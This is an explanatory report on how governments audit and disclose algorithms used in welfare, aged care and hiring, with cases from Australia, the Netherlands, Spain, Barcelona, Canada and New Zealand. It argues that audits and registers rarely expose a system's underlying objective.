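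If assessors carried out about as many assessments as in 2024–25, fewer than 1% led to a review request. That figure may understate how many people were dissatisfied, because a review can take up to 90 days and HelloCare reports that some families were afraid to ask for one in case they lost funding. Applicants also often don't know how their answers led to their level, which makes it hard to argue that the level is wrong.

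The Inspector-General of Aged Care relies largely on what older people, families and providers told her office. She has heard of people who received so little care at home that they felt they had to move into residential care, which costs the government about A$123,000 a year per person, compared with about A$30,000 for home care. Such accounts can't establish how often the algorithm is wrong. Measuring that would require an independent judgement of how much care each person should have received, and the designers had only experts' estimates.

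If the cases she describes are typical, the algorithm may not even control costs well. A department that judged it by spending on home care would count giving someone a low funding level as a saving, although that person might soon cost four times as much in residential care.

### What the Ombudsman examined

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the tool. HelloCare reported at the time that he was not investigating the algorithm itself. Critics compared this to marking wrong answers without checking the formula behind them. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) reports that the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the investigation but stressed that older people needed human oversight and accessible reviews.

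The Ombudsman's report of 26 October went further than critics had expected. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He criticised the department for not explaining how answers produced results, and called the tool a "technological black box". He recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests.

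In 2017 the Ombudsman's office had largely accepted the departments' account of Robodebt. This time it challenged a rule that parliament had passed. It recommended letting a delegate put a person's interests ahead of consistency, which would change part of the system's objective. But the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people received the wrong result, so the critics' complaint in April was still partly justified. He could not impose the change, and the department merely "noted" the recommendation.

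The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report appeared. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

### The Senate bill and the minister's concessions

In March 2026 Rae said the tool was "doing a good job". On 3 June the government made its first concession, announcing faster access for people with motor neurone disease, whose condition can worsen quickly. It changed the rules so that the diagnosis alone gives a person the five points needed for urgent priority. Someone whose health was failing just as fast for another reason still had to collect points for living alone or being at risk of homelessness.

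Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokesperson, had introduced a bill to restore the override. It would require the tool to "support, not replace" an assessor's professional judgement, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Decision letters would have to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and people assessed since November 2025 could ask for a reassessment if they believed the algorithm's result was wrong.

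The Senate passed the bill on 2 July, with only the governing Labor Party against. That morning Rae promised a change of his own, which would let delegates refer a difficult case to the head of the department, who could use discretion over the result. The government had already allowed delegates to send an assessment back if they found errors in it. The Inspector-General of Aged Care thought the new proposal fell well short of an independent clinical decision, and doubted whether the government accepted the principle of an override.

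Rae's plan moves the discretion from the person who has met the applicant to the head of a department that has to keep within a budget. The plan may still help people whose results are plainly absurd. By September the government had limited it to "clearly incorrect" results, according to *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement by the independent MP Kate Chaney. A level A$8,000 a year too low might not qualify. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

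Ruston's bill had yet to pass the lower house, and the Ombudsman found in October that assessors still had no authority to replace a result. In late November, a Senate committee that had been examining Support at Home for a year also backed an override. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee used its interim findings to call for an immediate change in the law. The committee also wanted a review of how much older people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

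An earlier Senate inquiry directly challenged the algorithm's objective. Its report, Parliament of Australia's *Aged care service delivery*, recommends that the government work towards ending the rationing of care packages, as fast as providers can deliver more of them. If there were enough packages for everyone, there would be little need for the priority algorithm, and giving one person a higher level would no longer lengthen another's wait. But the government decides how much to spend, and it has not committed to ending rationing.

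### Robodebt recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

In July 2023, the Royal Commission into Robodebt had recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions (recommendation 17.1). People would have a clear way to seek a review and an explanation in plain language, and agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions (recommendation 17.2). The Ombudsman found that the health department had complied with neither recommendation, although one department could hardly have created a national audit body by itself.

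The government worked slowly on the Royal Commission's recommendation 17.1. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) records a consultation from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, in which officials spoke to 46 stakeholders and received more than 40 submissions. While officials were considering the responses, the health department prepared and launched a new system in which the algorithm's result was final. In July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission reported, the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies. The framework's stated aim is "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making".

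Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, let people override high-risk ones, and give those affected a right to fast review. She argued that the government should not wait for complaints to pile up in one programme after another. As a private member's bill, it needs support from the government, which is preparing its own framework.

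These proposals would have made the aged care algorithm easier to challenge. If the full rules had been public, a dementia specialist could have calculated the level for a typical patient and shown that it was too low before thousands of people received their results. An override would have let assessors correct the level for individual patients. If many had done so for people with dementia, the department would also have had a reason to change the weights.

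None of these measures, as described, gives anyone the right to have the objective changed. The specialist would have no standing to demand different weights, and a successful review would normally affect only one person. Even the auditors proposed in 17.2 would examine only technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. They could find that the algorithm treated people with dementia unfairly, but the algorithm could pass all four checks even if the government set every funding level too low. Whether the Attorney-General's framework will go further depends on details the government has yet to settle.

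Another bill before parliament would let computers make "evaluative determinations" in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities. These determinations depend on discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner quoted by iTnews, said the bill would also make automated decisions harder to review.

The government has announced an independent review of how the algorithms set funding and priority, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could examine whether the weights reflect people's needs, which the Ombudsman did not test. The Inspector-General of Aged Care had asked in July that a review of the priority system cover this question and that the government publish the evidence and its response by the end of 2026.

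## What audits examine and what they leave out

The experts who will review Australia's aged care algorithms could examine whether the weights reflect what older people need, if the government asks them to. Auditors rarely have a free choice of the criteria they judge a system against. A statute, a funder or the agency under audit may set them before the work starts.

### Five kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Access | Timing | Power | Is the objective within its criteria? |
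|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme audit institution | Broad, by law | Usually after launch | Reports to parliament | Partly: whether the agency stated a goal and met it |
| Data protection authority | Can demand data and documents | Usually after launch | Can fine agencies and stop their use of data | Partly: whether the goal is lawful and the data necessary for it |
| Ombudsman | Can demand documents | Usually after complaints | Recommends | Yes, if the results are unreasonable |
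| Outside researcher | Whatever they can obtain | Usually after launch | Publicity | Yes, if data and funding allow |
| The agency itself | Complete | Any time, including before launch | Can change or stop the system | Yes, if managers allow it |

Only the agency can both examine a system before it affects anyone and change it on its own authority. It may also have the most to lose from an unfavorable finding. Australia's Human Services department learned in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging income nearly always differed from the ones its staff calculated, but it went ahead with Robodebt.

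An ombudsman's criteria are so broad that almost any harmful rule can count as unreasonable, so its findings depend heavily on how the office applies them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted the departments' account of Robodebt in 2017. In 2026, it recommended letting officials put an older person's interests ahead of an algorithm's result.

European data protection law requires agencies to have a specified, legitimate purpose for using personal data, and to use no more data than that purpose needs. A public body's purpose usually comes from the law it administers, and the regulator starts from that purpose, as the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, did in the childcare case. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the sixth edition of the authority's more general survey of algorithm risks, covers recruitment software.

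Supreme audit institutions, including Britain's National Audit Office, usually take the government's goals as their starting point. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) has three standing questions for every ministry, listed in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025* (2026): whether policy produced the desired results, whether the ministry is well run, and whether it handled its money according to the rules. For the first question, the minister decides which results are desired.

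### The Netherlands Court of Audit's nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit has written a set of questions that auditors can use for any government algorithm. It published them with a first review, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), which found that the government's algorithms centered on its own interests rather than those of citizens.

A year later the Court of Audit applied the questions to nine algorithms (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Algoritmes getoetst*, 2022). The auditors picked systems that had a large effect on people or businesses and that they thought agencies were most likely to be using badly, so the results don't represent the government as a whole. Each agency had to explain and document how it had limited every risk on the list. The auditors, who also saw the models, then rated the remaining risks as low, medium or high. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even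 one important point.

| What the algorithm does | Result | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Helps assess whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed | |
| Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Passed | |
| Sends municipalities signals for checking social assistance | Passed | |
| Helps assess housing benefit applications | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Helps assess state pension applications | Failed | Weak IT controls |
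| Scores businesses' applications for Covid-19 support | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No check for bias, no privacy assessment, weak IT controls |
| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | No clear agreement with the supplier, weak IT controls |
| Judges the quality of passport photos | Failed | No clear agreement with the supplier, no privacy assessment, weak IT controls |

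Where IT controls were weak, for example, an agency could not show that only authorised employees could open or change the algorithm. This is dangerous because an unauthorised change could affect thousands of payments. But the housing benefit system could have passed after its managers tightened access, without any change in how it treated applicants.

The Court of Audit's auditors check whether the agency has set a purpose for the algorithm, whether it has translated that purpose into the model and the data, and whether the owner, developers and users share it. In many cases, the agencies had a clear purpose. However, purpose is not among the 12 points in the court's summary of the nine results, and the auditors do not ask whether the purpose is right. The invented housing benefit agency could write down "finding overpayments", point to its target variable and satisfy the auditors, although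 its minister had promised to pay everyone correctly.

Other questions come closer to examining the algorithm's objective. The auditors check whether the use of data is proportionate, serves a statutory task and fits the purpose for which the agency collected the data. They also list the risk that an algorithm's performance measures do not match its goals, which was the problem with the American health care tool that predicted cost. But for that risk they ask only whether the agency has documented the model's quality, so an agency could answer yes by reporting how accurately the model predicts the wrong target.

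The childcare risk model was not among the nine because it was no longer in use. The auditors still discussed it as an example of the drawbacks of stopping an algorithm, noting that the benefits office needed more staff for its checks without it. They also reported the finding of discrimination. But in that passage they treated the search for errors as a sensible task and the model as a useful tool for it, and did not mention the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

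The audit did not stop any of the six algorithms that failed. The responsible state secretary asked the ministries to have their own information and privacy officers judge whether agencies could keep using the algorithms while fixing the problems, and the officers' answers satisfied her. Some agencies disputed the findings, and the Court of Audit called the responses from the police and the migration directorate worrying.

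### The later Dutch reviews

In October 2024 the Court of Audit published a survey of the Dutch central government's AI. According to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), it counted 433 systems that the government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed the dangers of around half of them, and only 5% were in the public algorithm register. The survey mainly examined whether agencies knew which systems they had and what could go wrong, which has to be established before anyone can discuss a particular system's goal.

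The Court of Audit's most recent algorithm audit covers iTrechter, a police system that uses profiles built on personal data. The auditors answered MPs' questions about it in June 2026, in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), published by the parliamentary committee on digital affairs (Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken). Every profile they examined had a clear purpose, but for about half, the police had not explicitly shown that the personal data were necessary or that less intrusive means would not be enough. The police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination.

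The police evidently found it easier to state the profile's purpose than to justify its necessity, because that requires comparing the profile with other ways of reaching the same goal. An auditor can check whether they made that comparison without having a view on the goal.

### What counts as success against fraud

Auditors who assess whether an agency met its goal also need a measure of success. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the supreme audit institution of the United States. Its guide for managers of federal programmes, *Combating Fraud* (2026), suggests tracking suspicious payments prevented, cases referred, cases substantiated, the average loss per case, savings, and the financial return on each dollar spent. It also advises managers to check that AI systems achieve their "intended objectives" and to look for bias and other social concerns.

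Managers may prefer different thresholds depending on which of these measures they use. At the lower of its two thresholds, the invented agency finds more overpayments and recovers more after the cost of checks, so a manager who counts substantiated cases or net savings will prefer that one. A manager who looks at the rate of return will prefer the higher threshold, where each euro spent on checks brings in €5.00 rather than €2.90. None of these measures includes the households that the agency checked without finding an overpayment.

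GAO gives some attention to people who are wrongly flagged. For example, it cites the US tax agency, which reviews its identity theft filters and changes or retires models with many false positives. GAO also warns that officials may overstate or understate the risk of fraud if their funding or pay depends on reducing it.

GAO's advice on deterrence is harder to apply safely to benefits. It cites guidance from a health care partnership that compares spending before and after a crackdown to estimate how much fraud the crackdown prevented. In one case, a lawsuit recovered $275 million, and deterrence saved an estimated $2.6 billion to $5.9 billion. Spending on a benefit would also fall if eligible people stopped claiming because they feared an investigation, and an auditor who looked only at the totals would count their lost income as prevented fraud.

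### How an audit can comply and still fail

A standard with a good aim can still allow audits that do not serve that aim. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines an American standard for testing software that interprets DNA from crime scenes. The software compares how well different explanations fit the evidence, for example that a mixed sample includes the defendant's DNA or that it contains only other people's. Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory has to test it and establish the range of samples for which it works acceptably. Some American judges have excluded results because the sample lay outside this range.

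Jin and colleagues compared five published test reports with the standard's formal requirements and concluded that all five could count as compliant. They then identified what the standard was meant to achieve at each stage of an audit, and found that the reports fell short at every stage. One aim, for instance, was that laboratories should use the failures they observe to limit where they use the software. The reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They also left out details outsiders would need to check their claims.

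Jin and colleagues trace this to the wording of the standard, which leaves important terms undefined and often requires laboratories only to "address" or "consider" a matter. Laboratories can do that with little or no testing. Five reports are a small sample, and a laboratory may have done work that it did not write up. But judges see the claim of compliance, and in one federal case the court counted it in favour of admitting the evidence.

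The Court of Audit's question about documented quality has a similar weakness, as would a new rule requiring agencies to "consider" whether their objective is appropriate. To be of much use, the rule would have to specify what agencies must document, such as the alternatives they rejected and the number of false flags they expect.

### An employment agency in Barcelona

The scope of an audit can be too narrow even when its methods are thorough. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of the recruitment service at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency. The service shortlists job seekers for employers. An analyst turns an employer's vacancy into search terms, runs them through a commercial platform called TalentClue, and chooses a shortlist from the results. The audit followed seven stages, from the arrival of a vacancy to the employer's choice, whereas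 many audits of hiring software cover only the software's output. It used about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

Overall, the service looked fair to women. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different when Galdón-Clavell separated the jobs by pay and hours. The last column below shows the women's rate divided by the men's. American regulators treat a ratio under 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, though European law has no such threshold.

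| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pays €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pays over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were also matched with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average. The shortlisting gap between women and men shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit's conclusion can depend on the year it is done.

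The audit can't establish what caused these differences. The data did not include candidates' qualifications or experience. Analysts could filter people by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform ranks candidates, either to the auditors or to the agency using it.

The audit's funding conditions restricted it to bias and fairness, so it did not cover whether Barcelona Activa should mainly fill vacancies quickly or help the people who have most trouble finding work. An agency that mainly wanted to help those people might deliberately shortlist the long-term unemployed more often than others, and equal shortlisting rates would then be a sign that it was failing.

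One result does concern whom the service is for. The data included nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that someone may have removed older people while preparing the dataset. If not, the service had excluded a group that often struggles to find work, and comparing candidates already on the platform would not have revealed it.

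### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most types of high-risk AI. Banks and insurers must do the same for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems that authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

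Benefits agencies do not have to meet this duty until 2 December 2027. Galdón-Clavell gives that date as the new deadline for high-risk systems used in employment, 16 months later than originally planned. Benefits systems are in the same annex and have the same deadline. The deadline for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

In the assessment, the agency must describe how it will use the system in line with its intended purpose, for how long and how often. It must also identify the groups affected, the harm they might suffer, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the system's provider had in mind. A benefits agency could accurately describe that purpose as "selecting applications with a high risk of overpayment"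 without having to explain why it ignored underpayments. A conscientious official could list the risk that a false flag might delay someone's rent payment, but the agency would not have to weigh that harm against the savings.

The agency sends the result to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and puts a summary in an EU database. It does not need the regulator's approval to go ahead. Claimants may read the summary, but Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act only encourages agencies to involve affected groups "where appropriate".

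Some systems will fall outside the duty. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably not count as AI. The Algemene Rekenkamer warned in its 2024 survey that agencies have an incentive not to classify their systems as high-risk, because high-risk systems face strict requirements.

### Four questions about power

Ragnedda and Ruiu propose adding four questions to existing audits and assessments, without creating a new regulator. They argue that if auditors start work after an institution has chosen its objective, the audit can give a political choice added authority in the eyes of the public.

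Auditors would first establish who defined the problem, which alternatives they considered, what would happen without automation, and why each proxy represents the social goal. In the invented agency, this would reveal the switch from correct payments to overpayments. The auditors would then examine who controls the data, the model and the contract. Barcelona Activa and the Dutch office that checks passport photos would both do badly here, since neither knew how its supplier's software worked.

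The third question is who gains and who bears the errors. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to count the delays, paperwork and appeals that an agency passes on to applicants as part of a system's performance, so that the harm of a false flag would no longer count as zero. Finally, auditors would check who can contest a decision and whether those people can get the information they need, reach a responsible official and get a remedy in time. Ragnedda and Ruiu add that affected communities should have standing to influence a system's objectives before it is used.

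A serious objection to auditors judging goals is that goals belong to elected governments. Voters can remove a minister who spends too much or too little on checking claimants, but they can't remove an auditor. If auditors could reject a goal as too harsh, they would be making welfare policy, and ministers would have good reason to restrict their access. The Court of Audit keeps to this limit. When MPs asked in 2026 why it had not recommended whether government organisations should share one digital workplace or keep two, it answered that this was a political choice.

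But in the same answer it reported that one supplier charged about €1,500 a year for each workplace and the other about €3,000, and that it could not explain the difference. Auditors can give parliament the facts it needs to choose without making the choice themselves. They can also insist that a choice be made and recorded. After the justice ministry drafted policy objectives for only one of the police's four tasks, the Algemene Rekenkamer suggested indicators to make the aims more concrete.

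An auditor could check whether someone with the authority to approve an algorithm's objective had done so, whether the cost estimate included the people the algorithm would wrongly affect, and whether the law allowed the objective. The 2022 Dutch audit has an example of the first check. The auditors described how the ministry and the agency running the Covid-19 support scheme had jointly weighed fast payment against the risk of misuse, and how the agency submitted later changes to the algorithm to the ministry. They did not say whether the balance was right, but they did point out that nobody had analysed the results in a way that would show whether the agency was approving and refusing the right applications.

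Robodebt would have failed all three checks in 2015. Cabinet had approved a plan that did not mention averaging, the costing assumed that far more people would reply than did, and the departments' own lawyers doubted that the method was legal. An auditor could have reported all of this without taking a position on whether Australia should recover more overpayments. The same checks would be useful where officials chose a target variable or threshold that no minister saw.

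They would have been much less useful against the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, which parliament and the highest administrative court backed and which helped pay for the checks. Answering Ragnedda and Ruiu's third question would at least have shown parliament the size of families' debts, but its members wanted tougher action on fraud at the time and might have left the rule as it was.

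## What disclosure shows about a system's objective

Auditors can usually see an agency's internal papers. Journalists, claimants and most members of parliament depend on what the agency publishes or hands over. They can read the agency's entry in an algorithm register or what the vendor wrote about the software, request documents under freedom of information law, or go to court for the source code. To work out the objective, they need to know the target variable, the threshold and how much money the agency expects to save.

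### Algorithm registers

British public bodies describe their algorithms on a standard template with two tiers. The first is a short summary. The second is for specialists such as journalists and researchers, and fills eight further sheets (*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, 2025). In 2022 officials added fields for a detailed description, the model's performance, and how complete and representative its data are (*Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open*, 2022). The template is compulsory only for the organisations and tools listed in a policy of December 2024. It is recommended for the wider public sector (*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*).

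A department could use the detailed description to give the target variable, the threshold and the expected savings, or it could describe how the tool helps staff instead. The British benefits department, DWP, named the target variable in its entry for the Universal Credit advances model, but the savings figure came from a letter to MPs. The performance field can also mislead, since the maker of the American health care tool could truthfully have reported that it predicted cost well.

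The Dutch register, which covered few of the central government's AI systems in 2024, can mislead in the same way. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check praises how the abandoned model selected applications to investigate, but whether it selected well depends on what investigators counted as "worth investigating".

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. Its fields include each system's name, description, main users, status, capabilities, data sources and results. They also cover the responsible organisation, the developer or vendor, and any banks of personal information the system draws on. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries. The team counted systems by status, developer and similar fields, then coded the descriptions by hand under three headings: how the system supports decisions, the administrative process around it,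 and the judgement left to staff. One researcher drafted the codes, and the whole team revised them. They did not calculate how often coders agreed, so the study's counts are more reliable than its interpretations.

Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appeared in the register. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa and permit applications, was missing, at least under that name. About a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Agencies rarely explained how staff learn to interpret a system's output, and many mentioned no risks or limits. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, uses 28 banks of personal information to flag high-risk travellers, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review a flag.

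Agencies were more open about efficiency. Many gave reducing workload or clearing backlogs as the purpose, which is a real objective but concerns the agency more than the people it serves. A few descriptions came close to naming a target variable. One model used for Employment Insurance identifies cases "where a recalculation will not result in any change", presumably so that staff can skip them. The description omits the confidence threshold for that prediction. If the threshold is too low, some people will keep receiving the wrong amount.

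Das and colleagues conclude that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability". They looked mainly for information about staff training, discretion and uncertainty, and did not count how many entries contained a target variable, a threshold or a savings figure. An agency can complete the description, capabilities and results fields without giving any of these three. An impact assessment could supply them, and Canada requires one for automated decision systems. But an earlier study they cite found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

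### What Australian agencies publish

In October 2025, Australia's information commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions (summarised in Carroll, 2026, *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*). Every agency had met its duty to publish information about its functions and decisions, but only four disclosed on their websites that they used automated decision-making. Nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, ten did not mention it, and none of the 23 had published a policy on it. Some of the agencies that did not mention it may never have used their authority, so the review does not show how many had something to disclose.

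Australian law already requires agencies to publish the rules and procedures they rely on when making decisions about the public. Income averaging seems to be such a rule, and Robodebt recipients could have compared a published version with the Social Security Act. The commissioner now wants agencies to list the decisions they automate, describe the types of automation, and publish their policies on using it.

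From 10 December 2026, a separate duty will require privacy policies to disclose which significant decisions a computer program makes or substantially shapes, and what kinds of personal information the program uses. A claimant should then be able to learn that software affected their case, but they won't learn whether it was designed to find fraud or small mistakes, or how many correct claims the agency expected to check.

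### An information request in New Zealand

A requester can ask an agency directly about an algorithm's objective. In June 2026 someone sent New Zealand's welfare ministry eight questions about fraud and automation. Four weeks later the ministry refused to answer any of them, but its reply is still informative (Ministry of Social Development, 2026).

| Information requested | Reason for refusal | What the reply reveals |
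|---|---|---|
| Systems used in benefit administration, compliance and fraud prevention, including data matching | No such documents exist | The ministry does not use AI or automated systems to detect potential fraud |
| Business cases, advice to ministers, pilots, planned investment and related papers | No such documents exist | The ministry has no written plans or advice on this |
| Estimates of fraud and of savings from automation | The ministry does not hold the information | No savings figure exists at the ministry |

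The last row is the most informative about a possible objective. Robodebt grew from a savings estimate, but the New Zealand ministry had no estimate of total fraud or of what automation might save. It did point to a 2021 report by British officials on losses across New Zealand's public sector. If a minister later announces a fraud system with a savings target, journalists can ask where the figure came from, since the ministry didn't have one in July 2026.

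The first row is less clear because the requester asked about data matching and risk scoring in benefit administration generally, but the ministry's explanation covers only detecting potential fraud. A program that compared tax records with declared income to find honest mistakes might fall outside that explanation, and a reader can't tell whether the ministry has one. DWP's parliamentary answer of October 2026 left a similar gap, because DWP did not count its accuracy reviews as fraud investigations.

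The explanation for the second row is also weak. An agency can discuss a system for years before using it, so not having one would not by itself explain why there are no briefings. Still, the ministry formally stated that no such documents exist, and the requester can ask the Ombudsman to investigate.

What an agency discloses depends heavily on how the request is worded. Someone who asks for "the algorithm" may get a technical description, or a refusal on security grounds, while someone who asks for the cost estimate and its assumptions is requesting the numbers a finance ministry would have wanted to see.

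### The Spanish ruling on BOSCO

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. Suppliers enter an applicant's details into government software called BOSCO, which checks them against the legal requirements and returns a green or red flag. The supplier has to follow the result. Rejected applicants are told why only if BOSCO could not complete the check.

Civio, a non-profit that monitors public institutions, had built an online tool for checking eligibility. Some people who qualified according to this tool reported that BOSCO had rejected them. In 2018, Civio asked the government for the code. The national transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code. Two courts upheld the decision to withhold the code.

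In September 2025 the Supreme Court reversed it. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) discusses at length the government's two main objections, copyright and security. The judges accepted that the state owned the copyright, but gave this little weight because the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to compete in a market. On security, they noted that releasing any program's code makes its weaknesses more dangerous. If that were reason enough to refuse, nobody could ever obtain public code. They added that outside scrutiny can uncover weaknesses early, and that an agency could limit how recipients use the code. DWP's concern about fraudsters hardly applies to BOSCO, since the requirements for the discount are already set out in published law.

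The government had also offered an explanation of how BOSCO worked. The Tribunal Supremo held that this was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check in detail whether the instructions matched the law. Civio alleged that BOSCO wrongly rejected widows and required a form of consent from large families that the rules did not mention. *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio's page on the case, dates the group's discovery of significant errors to 2019, six years before the ruling. Civio expects the code to show whether there are more.

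BOSCO is a favourable case for this kind of disclosure because Parliament and the government had published rules on who should get the discount, so a reader can compare the code with an objective stated elsewhere. The code can't show whether that objective was generous enough, or how many eligible people the government expected to miss out. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount, and that the previous government had estimated 2.5 million, which is still fewer than half. Correcting BOSCO's errors would not help people who never applied.

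*Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Civio was preparing to use the ruling to request information about algorithms in social security and public employment services. If some of these are trained models, the code may reveal less about the goal, because it can show which characteristics raise a score without identifying the outcome that developers trained the model to predict. Journalists investigating France's family benefits agency had the code of older models but learned the target variable from a training manual.

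### What a threshold in the code reveals

Code may contain the threshold, from which a reader can sometimes calculate how much weight the agency gave to the harm of a false flag. The invented housing benefit agency set its threshold *t* at (*c* + *h*) / (*R* + *h*), where *c* is the cost of a check, *R* the sum recovered from an overpayment and *h* the harm of a false flag. Solving for *h* gives

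*h* = (*t* × *R* − *c*) / (1 − *t*)

Suppose the reader finds a threshold of 0.325 in the code, and a budget paper gives €1,500 for *R* and €150 for *c*. Then *h* is €500, whereas a threshold of 0.10 would make it zero. The reader needs both the code and the budget paper to work out this value judgement.

A threshold shows how an agency values the harm of a false flag only if the agency chose it by weighing harms against benefits. If the agency has staff for 600 checks, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 selects the same 600 households in the example. A reader who found 0.3 in the code would calculate that the agency valued the harm of a false flag at about €430, when it might never have considered that harm. To rule this out, the reader needs a document that explains why the agency chose the threshold.

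### What vendors disclose

When an agency buys software, it may not have the code or know exactly what the model predicts. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has tried to address this with a FactSheet of 23 open questions for companies that want to sell AI to governments. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two reviewers scored each sheet on a three-point scale for how much information it contained.

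Vendors did best at describing what their product was for and where it might not work, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, and some said little more than that they had collected it using "proprietary methods". Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a performance measure. No vendor reported a test on publicly available data, so a buyer could not easily repeat the vendors' tests.

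A clear statement of intended use can leave out the proxy, even though it may look like a statement of the objective. The maker of the American health care tool could have written that its product "identifies patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra care". That would have described the intended use clearly without telling a hospital that the score predicted cost. A buyer would have the best chance of discovering the proxy in the answers on training data and testing, which vendors mostly left vague.

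The vendors had reasons for this. Several worried that competitors would obtain their answers through public records laws. Others had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it had been trained on. Many also understandably treated the FactSheet as advertising, since buyers look for products in the coalition's searchable list of completed sheets.

The advertising does contain some evidence about objectives. In the performance section of the form, several vendors reported business results, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". They evidently believed their customers wanted to save staff time. Similarly, one city official said in an interview that they did not care how a product worked as long as it solved the problem.

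Kuehnert and colleagues partnered with the coalition, and their sample covers companies that chose to take part. Many of the products were chatbots, permit tools and writing aids, so the results may not carry over to fraud detection. The researchers recommend using the sheets to start a conversation with the vendor, and independent audits or trials to judge quality. For an agency buying a risk score, that conversation should begin with the exact outcome the model predicts. The agency also has to decide what threshold it wants, since the vendor cannot know how much a false flag harms the agency's claimants.

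### Where the objective was written down

In the earlier cases, the documents that revealed the objective were usually not the code.

| Case | Where the objective appeared | What the code could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ministerial briefing and Cabinet papers with the savings estimate | The system divided annual income evenly |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Memos on fraud, business cases and the all-or-nothing rule | Risk indicators and their weights |
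| Rotterdam | The 2018 project report, with the definition of "unlawful" and the expected savings | 315 variables and how the model combined them |
| Amsterdam | The definition of "worth investigating" and the savings estimate | 15 characteristics and the threshold |
| French family benefits | The training manual and, later, the technical note | Household characteristics and their weights |
| Universal Credit advances | The register entry for the target; evidence to MPs for the savings goals | Variables, weights and threshold |
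| Australian aged care | Possibly papers from the 2024–25 budget, none of them publicly known | How answers lead to a funding level |

Disclosing the code would have helped most with Robodebt, because anyone who knew the law could have spotted the income averaging and objected. But the code would not have shown them that the savings depended on it.

The code used for Dutch childcare benefit would have shown outsiders least about the main harm. If the benefits office had published its whole risk model in 2013, readers could have criticised the use of nationality, but they would not have found the all-or-nothing rule or the requirement that data-driven checks pay for themselves.

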